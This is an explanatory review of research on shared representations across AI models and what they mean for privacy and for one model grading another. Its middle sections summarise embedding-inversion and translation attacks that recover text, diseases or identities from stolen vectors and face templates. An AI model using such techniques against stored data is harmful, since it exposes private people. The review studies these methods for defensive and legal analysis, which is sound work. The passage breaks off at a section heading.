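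To find Obama's cell, the researchers gave a model prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of his name. They expressed this activity as z, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. Each neuron then got a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

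Suppose one neuron has z values of 10 and 12 on two prompts. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1, so S is 121. Another neuron, with values of 4 and 20, has a slightly higher mean of 12 but a standard deviation of 8, so its S is 18. The neuron with the highest S becomes the candidate cell.

Yona and colleagues did this for 200 well-known entities, 48 of them people, in seven models from five families. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where 99 per cent of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5, out of 28. Obama's top neuron was number 10,941 in layer 2, and it also ranked first for most misspellings and variants of his name. The version trained to follow instructions had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

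The researchers then tested whether the cells affect recall. When they multiplied the activity of Obama's cell by −3, the model's recall of facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12 on a scale that compares it with recall for unknown names, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of suppression test, including the cells for 26 of the 48 people.

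The second test activates a cell when the name is absent. The researchers replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the hidden state at X to the average for all entities, and switched on one entity's cell, such as Obama's. They counted a success if the start of a correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens. On 109 questions that the model could answer given the real name, activating the right entity's cell succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time. Using the average state alone and activating another entity's cell each succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time. The 63.3 per cent figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity.

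The effects were much weaker in other families:

| Model | Cells that pass the suppression test (of 200) | Of those, entities that pass the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, gave weaker results. Its top neuron for Obama was number 2,883 in layer 0, and activating it had little effect.

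Every model had candidate neurons in early layers, though outside the Qwen family the candidates were more spread out and tended to be in deeper layers. The stability score may favour early layers because it is higher for neurons that change little between prompts. Hidden states in early layers contain less information from the surrounding sentence, so they vary less.

None of this shows that the models disagree about Obama. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and one model may spread information across many neurons that another concentrates in one. The swaps in *Plato's Key* worked between Llama-3.1-8B and models from other families, so a whole hidden state can transfer between models even where single neurons have little effect. Two models could retrieve facts about Obama in different ways and still represent him as similar to the same people.

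### Many names for one person

If a hidden state identifies a person, it should be similar for "Barack Obama" and "President Obama", and different when "Obama" means Michelle. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They repeated each sentence in the input, so that each model had already processed the words after a name when it reached the name again. They took the hidden state at the last token of that second mention and reduced it to 20 numbers.

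Their score measures how well the cluster of vectors around an entity's average matches its true mentions. Suppose the cluster around Barack Obama's average contains ten vectors, and eight of them are mentions of him. Its purity is 0.8. If the texts mention him 16 times in all, the cluster contains half of his mentions, so its inverse purity is 0.5. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.62.

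The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on names that could refer to several entities, and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with several names. They did worse when an entity's names had little in common. Llama-2-7B, for example, scored only 0.5 on Saski Baskonia, a basketball team also known as Taugrés. The method that produced the 20 numbers picks the directions that best separate the known entities. The scores therefore show that a hidden state contains enough information to tell entities apart, but they don't show that identity is its most prominent feature.

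Sakata and colleagues compared each model with the true identities, not with the other models, so their comparison doesn't show whether the models represent people alike. Two models could both separate Barack from Michelle Obama perfectly even if one placed him nearest to Joe Biden and the other nearest to Michelle.

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tried to recover names from hidden states. For each layer, they trained one extra vector that prompts the model to write out the name a hidden state came from. The best models reproduced up to 65 per cent of names exactly from the hidden state alone. The figure rose to 93 per cent when the models could copy from the original text.

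This ability seems specific to names. When the researchers retrained the vectors on random three-token sequences, the best model reproduced only 9 per cent of them. The method, which they call the Entity Lens, can also reveal an entity the text doesn't name. For the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it produced "Paris" and then "Eiffel Tower" in the later layers of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model.

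### Obscure people and people who share a name

These studies provide little evidence about private individuals. Yona and colleagues chose popular entities, and Sakata and colleagues left out any with fewer than five mentions. The best evidence on rare names comes from Morand and colleagues, who counted how often each name appears in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. How well a model could reproduce a name depended more on the name's frequency than on its length. For less common names, the hidden state at the last token often didn't even contain the full name, although the models could usually find and copy it when given the surrounding text.

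Models will probably also agree less about obscure people. If names follow the square-root pattern that Bangachev and colleagues found for words, the shortfall in agreement would be ten times as large for someone who appears in the training text a hundredth as often as a celebrity.

Some agreement would remain, because a name itself carries information. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well spelling alone predicts when historical figures lived. Earlier researchers had trained linear probes to read these dates from Llama-2's hidden states. The probes explained 79 per cent of the variation in dates for the 7-billion-parameter model and 83 per cent for the 70-billion one. Garg's simple predictor, which used only sequences of two to four letters in each name, explained 60 per cent. Two models could therefore agree on roughly when an obscure person lived without having learned anything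 about that person.

Shared names cause a different problem. Michael Jackson was the name of both a singer and an English writer on beer. Given only the name, most models would probably represent the singer, so they would agree with one another but be wrong when the name referred to the writer.

Context can separate entities that share a name. In Llama-2-7B, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state start out mixed together but are clearly separated by layer 8. Sakata and colleagues found that the model's score on ambiguous names rose from 0.38 to 0.87 over the same layers. For two private people with the same name, the weights contain no biographies to match with the context, so any difference between their vectors has to come from the text itself.

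Entity cells mostly come before layer 8, and some seem to respond to a word rather than an entity. In the map that Yona and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-7B, Helen of Troy shares a top cell with the city of Troy, and the football club Atlético de Madrid shares one with Madrid. The researchers recorded activity at the last token of each name, which is probably the same within each pair. These pairs suggest that some cells don't encode identity, at least by themselves, although the researchers interpret the cells' resistance to misspellings as a sign that they do.

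### What hidden states reveal about a user

Users unknown to a model can reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat-13B. To get conversations in which these attributes were known, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute. After the last message, they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and read the hidden state at its end.

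The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the model has an internal model of its user. In October 2026, Garg tried the same task without a language model. The replacement was a simple classifier that counts words, pairs of words and short sequences of letters:

| Attribute | Probe on hidden states | Word and letter counts | Counts, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's |
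|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | not available |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 90% |

All four probes' accuracies fall within the margin of error of classifiers trained on word and letter counts. The role-playing models had instructions to make each conversation reflect the user's attribute, so the text itself contained clues to it. Some of those clues came from the writing style of the model playing the user, which is why the count-based classifiers did worse when Garg trained them on one model's conversations and tested them on the other's. The probes' accuracy therefore can't establish whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users.

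Chen and colleagues had two other kinds of evidence, which Garg did not re-examine. One came from steering the model. They trained a second set of probes, added these probes' directions to the hidden states, and asked GPT-4 which of two answers suited which kind of user. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the attribute. In one example, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after steering towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. This is better evidence than the probes' accuracy, because it shows that the directions affect what the model writes. But a direction might represent low prices as a topic rather than a belief that the user is poor.

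The other evidence came from 19 volunteers who chatted with the system. After six turns, it identified their age, gender and education correctly 78 per cent of the time on average. Labelling every volunteer a college-educated adult woman would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time on average, because all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

### Miso soup and beer

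The role-played conversations mixed stereotypes with everything else that might reveal a user's group. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 conversations built from templates to separate the stereotypes from the other clues. A simulated user either stated a group at the start ("I am a 16-year-old") or didn't. Over six rounds, the user then asked for advice about neutral things, such as bread and water, or about things people associate with a group, such as miso soup and beer.

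The researchers trained their probes only on the opening introductions, which didn't mention miso soup, so any link between the soup and "Asian" had to come from the language model. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier probes. However, the researchers added a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" before reading the hidden state, which may prompt an inference that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

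This study tested three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with the same kinds of simulated users, so it comes close to comparing how models represent the same strangers. All three shifted towards stereotyped groups, but by very different amounts. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe labelled the user Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 7.4 per cent when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero. It's hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the models themselves, because each has its own probe, and Gemma's became erratic even in some neutral conversations.

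Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users said about themselves. Gender stereotypes that contradicted a user's stated gender affected all three models, and Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of these conversations. Steering the hidden states towards the stated group largely corrected this. When the user had not stated a group, steering towards "no information" worked poorly, and answers to some questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often.

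The models' answers often did not reveal what the probes found. When a user who had not stated their group asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Asking a model directly what it has inferred about someone is therefore a poor test of what its hidden states contain.

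### Real users are harder to read

Few real users mention one stereotype after another. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 real conversations from two collections in which users reported their own demographics. One collection, PRISM, covers 1,500 people from 75 countries.

The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to infer seven attributes of each PRISM user. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. Linear probes on the hidden states of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B generally beat that strategy in some later layers, but their scores were low. Even when the probes chose between two equally common groups, their best scores were around 70 out of 100, compared with about 50 for random guessing.

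They then added questions about salary, benefits, law, politics and health to the end of the conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the two most different groups were only about $360 apart on average. Between individual conversations, the gap could reach $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's demographics did. Users who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had discussed budgets or job hunting got lower ones.

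A model can still treat two groups differently without representing either group, because different groups discuss different topics. For example, younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower recommendations.

The models didn't always respond to a topic in the same way. Gemma tended to give more favourable legal advice to users who had discussed abortion, while Qwen3.6 27B tended to give them less favourable advice. These differences in outputs don't show whether the hidden states also differed.

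### The comparison that is missing

The closest published work, *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), compares a model with people instead of with other models. It starts from 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as "joyful to miserable". Two traits are close if people who rate a character high on one tend to rate the same character high on the other. To get matching directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers had it respond to everyday situations as a joyful character and as a miserable one, then subtracted one average hidden state from the other.

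This gave two tables of relations among 385 traits, one from people and one from the model, and the correlation between them was 0.77. The model's two main dimensions resembled social warmth and intellectual competence, which psychologists had already found in human judgements. The structure didn't depend on using character names in the prompts, although names raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.78 on the 220 traits that the researchers could compare.

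The result concerns how traits relate to each other, and two models could share that structure but represent different people as warm. But Geng and colleagues also measured the dialogue of 256 other characters along the trait directions, and the resulting profiles agreed with human ratings. Repeating that measurement in several models would show whether the same characters get similar profiles in each.

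A direct test on real people would start with perhaps 1,000 names, ranging from heads of state to people with only a few mentions online. Several models from different developers would process each name in the same sentences. The researchers would choose the layer in advance, to avoid inflating the scores, and then count how many nearest neighbours each person shares between models.

The main difficulty is choosing the right chance level. Suppose the 1,000 people fall into 20 groups of 50, such as French footballers and Indian politicians. If two models separate the groups but place people within each group at random, a person's ten nearest neighbours in each model will come from the same 49 people. The models will share 10/49 of those neighbours on average, or 0.20, compared with 0.01 for lists drawn at random from the whole set. They would seem to agree about twenty times more than chance,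 even though they agree only on which group each person belongs to.

Changing the shuffling correction described earlier to swap people only within their group would address this problem. Any remaining agreement would reflect how the models encode individuals, to the extent that the groups account for all other sources of agreement.

Invented names would provide another baseline. The weights can hold no biography for someone who doesn't exist, so any agreement must come from the names themselves. Researchers could also take pairs of people who share a name, add a sentence identifying each person, and test whether models separate them in the same way. Some developers publish their training text, so for their models researchers could count how often each person is mentioned and check whether the models agree less about people who are mentioned less often.

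For strangers, both models could be given the same PRISM conversations. Both will place users near each other if those users discussed the same topic, so the test would have to compare conversations on a single topic and check the results against a baseline of word counts. PRISM has about five conversations per person, so a harder test could check whether the models place one person's conversations together when the topics differ. The same design would work for CVs, but it would not test whether the models reject the same applicants, which is a question about their outputs.

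The result for obscure people matters most for privacy. If models' representations of them were no more alike than their representations of invented names, converting one model's hidden state for a private person's name into another model's format would reveal little beyond what the name itself suggests. Similarity well above that level would mean the hidden state carries information about the person that another model could use.

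## What does a shared structure mean for privacy?

Companies that offer search by meaning usually store an embedding of each document in a vector database. Two models' embeddings of the same text look unrelated, but if they differ by little more than a rotation, an outsider may be able to undo the rotation and use a stolen database without the model that produced the embeddings. Some researchers argue that a stolen face template becomes worthless once the system switches to another network, but that may not hold if the two networks' representations also differ by little more than a rotation.

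### What one model already gives away

Much of what embeddings leak does not depend on convergence. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) found that attackers who could run the model that produced the embeddings could recover 50 to 70 per cent of the words in a sentence. With only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, the attackers also did 1.5 to 3 times as well at identifying who wrote a text as earlier methods based on writing style.

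Vec2Text, a 2023 method, reconstructs text from a stolen vector by guessing a text, embedding the guess, comparing the result with the vector and revising the guess. It recovers about 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly, according to *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026). *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the result for short questions, but found that the method works less well on unfamiliar text and is sensitive to length. On one collection, its reconstructions scored 58 out of 100 for overlap with the original wording, compared with 81 in the first Vec2Text study.

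An attacker has to run every guess through the model that made the stolen vector, so blocking access to that model offers real protection unless another model can be used in its place.

### Translating vectors without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their attacker has a collection of vectors from an unknown model, can't run that model, and knows only that the vectors represent text in, say, English. The attacker can run a different embedding model, but only on other texts, and so can compare only the overall shapes of the two collections of vectors. Earlier methods for linking two models generally needed vectors for the same texts from both.

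The four people from the first section show why shape might be enough to match points between models, and when it isn't. Suppose we have model A's points without names and want to match them to the named points in model B. The four points form a rectangle, which fits onto itself in four ways, so we can't tell which corner is Ana. Now add a fifth person, Ella, at (1, 0) in model A and at the corresponding point in model B. Each person then has a different set of distances to the others, so only one match is possible. Real collections of text are much more irregular than these five points. Although the individual texts differ, both collections will have dense regions for common subjects, and those regions should lie in similar positions relative to one another.

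The researchers' method, vec2vec, trains a network that carries both models' vectors into a common latent space and out again into either format. Converted vectors must be statistically indistinguishable from the target model's real ones. That alone would not preserve meaning, because a map could put football where cookery belongs and still produce a realistic collection. Jha and colleagues therefore add three constraints. A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own format should return unchanged, and so should one that goes to the other model's format and back. The similarity of any two texts should also survive conversion, which means keeping

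(xᵢ · xⱼ − F(xᵢ) · F(xⱼ))²

small, where xᵢ and xⱼ are two original vectors and F is the conversion. For one pair of models, removing either the round trip to the other model or the rule about similarities cut the share of correct matches from 91 per cent to zero.

### Good matches on Wikipedia, poor ones on patient records

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million short passages for each model, from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. The average cosine between a converted vector and the correct one ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across 20 conversions among five models. As with the hidden states discussed earlier, a high cosine can be misleading. A comparison method reached 0.85 for one pair of models while matching almost no passages correctly.

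A more informative measure is how often the nearest vector in the target model belongs to the same text. This rate depends on whether the two models were built from the same earlier model. Three of the five are further-trained versions of BERT, an older language model, and the other two are based on different models.

| Text | Candidates | Both from BERT, no conversion | Both from BERT, vec2vec | Different starting models, vec2vec |
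|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 99–100% | 99–100% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 89–100% | 91–100% | 53–100% |
| Patient records | 8,192 | 59–100% | 46–100% | 1–60% |

Converting the BERT descendants' vectors with vec2vec was hardly necessary, because they were already compatible, and on patient records conversion made the match worse in four of six cases. Only the last column is evidence of convergence. Almost none of those vectors matched without conversion. With it, matching was excellent on text like the training text, but on patient records half of the 14 conversions found the right record at most 12 per cent of the time. That is still far above chance, about 0.01 per cent.

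The medical test also differs from a real theft because the translator had learned from a million Wikipedia vectors produced by the supposedly unknown model. A thief with only a hospital's database wouldn't have those vectors, but could train on the stolen records and compare them with other medical text. Neither the Wikipedia test nor the medical one shows how well that would work.

### What the converted vectors revealed

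A thief can learn something from a vector without matching it to a known text. Jha and colleagues embedded a list of labels with the known model and picked the labels closest to each converted vector. For tweets, with 19 possible topics, the closest label was right 24 to 37 per cent of the time when converting between models with different starting points. Using the correct model throughout gave 24 to 34 per cent, so conversion lost almost no accuracy, but the labelling technique was weak even without conversion.

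The patient records had 2,673 possible disease labels. With converted vectors, at least one of the ten closest labels was correct in 9 to 36 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 20 per cent for unconverted vectors and 76 to 100 per cent when the researchers used the correct model. Two of the 14 conversions did no better than unconverted vectors. The correct guesses would breach some patients' confidentiality, although the thief couldn't easily tell which guesses were right.

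Jha and colleagues also tried to reconstruct 50 emails from the energy company Enron. Some reconstructions contained names, companies or the gist of a message. GPT-4o judged that up to 80 per cent of the reconstructions revealed something about the original, depending on the models. The corresponding figure for tweets was 67 per cent. But any leaked information counted, so a vague sentence about business could pass. Pairing reconstructions with the wrong emails would show how often GPT-4o reports a leak anyway.

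The method needed a lot of data. For one pair of models, it matched 92 per cent of passages when it had a million vectors from the unknown model, 81 per cent with 50,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. Training was also unreliable. With a fixed amount of training, 14 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent accuracy for two related models, but only 3 of 15 did for two unrelated ones. The researchers kept the best of several runs, but a thief with no matching texts couldn't measure accuracy directly and would need another way to tell which run had worked.

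### Ten minutes on an ordinary processor

Those obstacles were mostly specific to vec2vec. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the trained network with a linear map close to a rotation. The method groups each collection into broad themes, matches themes across collections by comparing how similar each one is to the others in its own collection, then refines the map. It used about 26,000 passages per model and ran in under ten minutes without a graphics processor, whereas vec2vec usually took one to seven days with one. On the same 20 conversions, it found the right passage 96 to 100 per cent of the time, and repeated runs gave nearly identical results. Dar found occasional failures for one pair of models, where accuracy fell to about 90 per cent.

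The map is close to a rotation, so this result is stronger evidence of shared geometry than the original one, though the models probably trained on much of the same web text. Dar drew both collections from the same question-and-answer data, which guarantees that their themes correspond. Dar also did not test patient records or try to infer anything about a text's contents.

A thief who knows even a few of the original texts has an easier task. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attacks that use a small number of leaked documents and their embeddings to recover text from systems the attacker has never seen.

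### Why a secret rotation is weak protection

One popular defence applies the same secret rotation to every vector in a database. Rotation preserves the distances between vectors, so searches still work, but unpaired translation relies on those same distances. Even without unpaired translation, Kurilenko recovered a secret rotation from known texts, using about half as many texts as the original vectors had entries. A thief with a reference collection containing the same paragraphs could then identify 99.8 per cent of them. Multiplying every vector by a secret number offers even less protection because, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out, anyone can cancel it by rescaling the vectors to a standard length.

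Kurilenko's own scheme, SHARD, leaves a short part of each vector public and gives different groups of documents different secret rotations for the rest. When the attacker didn't know the rotation, a score for how many words the attacker recovered fell from 0.665 to 0.242. With a longer public part and eight known texts, the score regained much of that loss. Even after the secret rotations were changed, the public part of a vector, or the length of the protected part alone, was enough to link at least 99.96 per cent of the records that appeared in both the old and new copies of a database. Kurilenko says SHARD does not offer unlinkability or replaceable templates.

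Adding random noise has a different weakness, which is that an attacker can learn to remove it. Vec2Text does badly on slightly noisy vectors, but Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a network to remove the noise first. This improved a standard measure of the recovered text by about 154 per cent over the earlier method. Their attacker could still query the model that produced the vectors, so this risk comes from a single model and not from convergence. Convergence is still relevant, because noise mild enough to keep searches accurate also preserves much of the geometry that translation uses. Kurilenko tested noise with a formal privacy guarantee, in which a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, search quality was at most 0.011 out of 1. The only settings that matched SHARD's search quality had ε = 32,768, and at those settings an attacker could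 link at least 99.5 per cent of the records.

Full encryption avoids the problem, since a thief without the key never sees the vectors. But according to Kurilenko, searching a million documents without decrypting them or the query takes too much computation to be practical.

### Can someone replace a stolen face template?

An Illinois law on biometric privacy gives biometric data special protection partly because people can change a stolen password but not their face. Bhatta and colleagues reply that a thief who breaches a recognition system usually steals a template, which depends on the network that made it. They propose training many equally accurate copies of a network. If someone steals a user's template, the operator moves that user to another copy and stores a new template, without re-enrolling anyone else.

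They measure the proposal against an international standard, ISO/IEC 24745, which asks for three kinds of protection as well as continued accuracy:

- **Irreversibility**: nobody can feasibly reconstruct the original face from the template.
- **Unlinkability**: nobody can easily tell that templates in two databases belong to the same person.
- **Renewability**, also called revocability: the operator can cancel a template and issue a new one.

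Bhatta and colleagues argue that templates are unlinkable because linking one to another model is very hard without detailed knowledge of its training. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that independently trained templates are "transferable rather than revocable". As an earlier section described, a linear map fitted on other people's photographs makes two face networks' templates largely comparable, and this doesn't require knowing how either network was trained.

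Besides the stolen template, an attacker needs both networks' vectors for a common set of photographs to fit the map. A service that returns embeddings to anyone who uploads a picture would provide these vectors, while one that returns only "match" or "no match" would make them much harder to get. Jha and colleagues, and Dar, demonstrated translation without such paired vectors on text, not on face templates, so secrecy about the new network may still offer some protection.

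A shared structure weakens unlinkability most, because someone with two leaked databases and a suitable map could search for people who appear in both, even if the operators used different networks. It weakens renewability less directly. A converted template is only a vector, so to impersonate Ana the attacker would have to bypass the camera and submit the vector, or turn it into a convincing face. But even after she is issued a new template, an attacker can still use the old one to find her new record. Rubab and colleagues tested different networks instead of Bhatta and colleagues' copies, but copies with the same design and training data should, if anything, be easier to map onto each other.

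### From a template to a description, a likeness or a name

Mapping face templates into the embedding spaces of general models, which connect images with words, threatens irreversibility. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, fitted linear maps from four face networks to several such models. They used only pairs of embeddings of the same photograph, one from each model, and no labels. Where the data identified the people pictured, they tested the maps on people left out of the fitting.

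After conversion, someone could search a database of templates with plain-language queries such as "an old person". With CLIP as the general model, converted templates from the best face network scored 0.765 on a measure of search accuracy, almost the same as CLIP's own embeddings of the photographs (0.767). Unconverted templates scored 0.278, about chance.

**Likeness.** An image generator produced a face from each converted template. Across seven attributes, such as glasses, a beard or hair shade, the faces matched the original photographs 76 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for faces generated from unconverted or randomly converted templates. The faces looked plausible but didn't resemble the person closely enough to be recognised. A recognition network scored their similarity to the real person at 0.04 to 0.16, compared with about 0.5 for two photographs of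 the same person and 0.08 for photographs of strangers. Most of the loss came from the generator, since even faces made from embeddings that needed no conversion scored only 0.10 to 0.17.

**Name.** CLIP associates some faces with names. Given 500 celebrity names, it picked the right one for 61 to 63 per cent of templates from two face networks and about 17 per cent from the other two. Guessing would be right 0.2 per cent of the time. Success depended heavily on fame. In a collection of news photographs, CLIP correctly named 95 per cent of templates from people with more than 50 photographs, but 12 per cent from people with one. Private people who have never been in the news should be even harder to name.

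A linear map adds no information about a person, so everything it reveals was already in the template or in the general model. Researchers could already read attributes from face templates, or reconstruct faces, by training a separate tool for each network. The shared structure reduces this work because one simple map lets them use existing tools. Rubab and colleagues suggest designing protected templates that still work for matching but resist linear maps to public models. They leave building and testing such templates to future work.

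### What would it mean to erase someone?

EU law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation delete their personal data. The first difficulty with a stored embedding is that it may not actually be deleted. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) describes vector databases that mark a record as deleted but leave its vector in storage, from which Vec2Text can still recover some of the text. Applying a secret rotation to the vectors didn't help, because the rotation was stored in the server's settings. The attacker could reverse it and reconstruct the text as well as from unprotected vectors. This problem would exist even if no two models were alike, because it arises within a single system.

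Convergence means that another model may be able to read an organisation's stored vectors even after the organisation has deleted the original documents and retired the embedding model. The safe course is to delete the vectors too, including backups and any copies held by suppliers.

Facts in a language model's weights are hard to erase. Suppose ten developers trained models on the same news article about Ben. If one developer removes the facts from its model, the other nine can still repeat them, and any new model trained on the article will learn them again. This happens because the models share training data, so it would happen even if their representations were completely different. Ben would need to have the article taken down or ask every developer to delete the facts.

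Similar representations could matter for privacy if a developer removes a model's ability to recall a fact but leaves the fact in its weights. *Plato's Key* used converted states to recover some facts that a model stored but failed to recall. Nobody had deliberately erased those facts, so the result only suggests a test. After erasing someone from one model, researchers could insert another model's converted state for that person's name and see whether the first model recalls the facts again. They would have to rule out that the inserted state already contained the answer.

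### Embeddings and models in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if the holder or anyone else could identify them by means they are reasonably likely to use. The GDPR defines biometric data as data that come from technical processing of a person's characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A face template in a working recognition system fits this definition, whichever network made it. Biometric data get extra protection when an organisation uses them to identify someone. The GDPR doesn't mention text embeddings, so whether it covers them depends on whether someone could realistically link them to a person.

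In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data, from which an organisation has removed direct identifiers, are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. Whether they are can depend on whether the recipient has a realistic way to identify the people in the data.

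Neither decision settles what happens when only a different model can read an embedding. But convergence affects the test because it changes what means are realistic. A company that receives vectors without the model that made them might argue that it can't learn about anyone from them. Dar's results weaken that argument for large collections of ordinary text. The argument is stronger for specialised data, because the matches on patient records were poor, though a better method could change that.

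The law itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a wider package, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They will now negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. The effect on embeddings will depend largely on whether the new standards accept keeping the model secret as adequate protection.

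## Do different models reach the same judgements and make the same mistakes?

Shared structure might also lead many models to judge the same person the same way. Researchers can test this by comparing the models' answers, which lets them include commercial models whose hidden states are not public. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and chat replies, where dozens of models are easy to compare at once.

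### Why wrong answers tell us more

If two models each get 90 out of 100 questions right, they must agree on at least 80, even if they never miss the same question. Overall agreement therefore shows little except that both models are competent.

Shared wrong answers are more informative than shared right ones because there are more ways to be wrong. Error agreement is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that each pick at random among the three wrong ones will match a third of the time. If error agreement is well above chance, either the models have something in common or something about the questions leads them to the same mistakes.

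Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured it on two public leaderboards:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Error agreement expected by chance | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Average error agreement | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

The chance level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options.

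Kim and colleagues then estimated which features are associated with higher error agreement. Sharing a developer added 0.07 on Hugging Face and 0.02 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 0.08 on Hugging Face, but the architectures of HELM's models aren't consistently known because many are proprietary. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. For two models from different companies, the estimates imply an error agreement of 0.52 if both are one standard deviation below average accuracy, 0.60 if both are average and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation above. In concurrent work, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A later section discusses how this affects one model's ability to oversee another.

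On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Convergence alone is unlikely to explain such an unusually close match, so the averages may include related models that outsiders can't identify.

In a test closer to judging people, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs. The researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand and calculated how far each model's rating was from theirs. For two typical models from different companies, these gaps had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because both gaps are measured from the same human rating. If the human was too harsh on an applicant, every model looks too generous by the same amount. The next section covers the study's hiring simulation,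 which uses these ratings.

### When one model marks another

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which the grading model's own answers serve as the answer key.

Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and nothing else. Both miss the other 20 questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of these, the judge marks all 12 as correct and gives the weaker model a score of 72 instead of 60. Now suppose a stronger model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80. The judge wrongly rejects the ten extra correct answers. It accepts perhaps six of the stronger model's answers to the ten questions both miss, so the stronger model scores 86 instead of 90.

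On HELM, every judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Some gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge's scores for each model against correct answers before relying on them.

Adding more judges helps less than we might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A judge made an error when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

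k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Simulated panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three sets of sentences that Kohli used. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all crossed company lines.

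### Bad questions can make models agree

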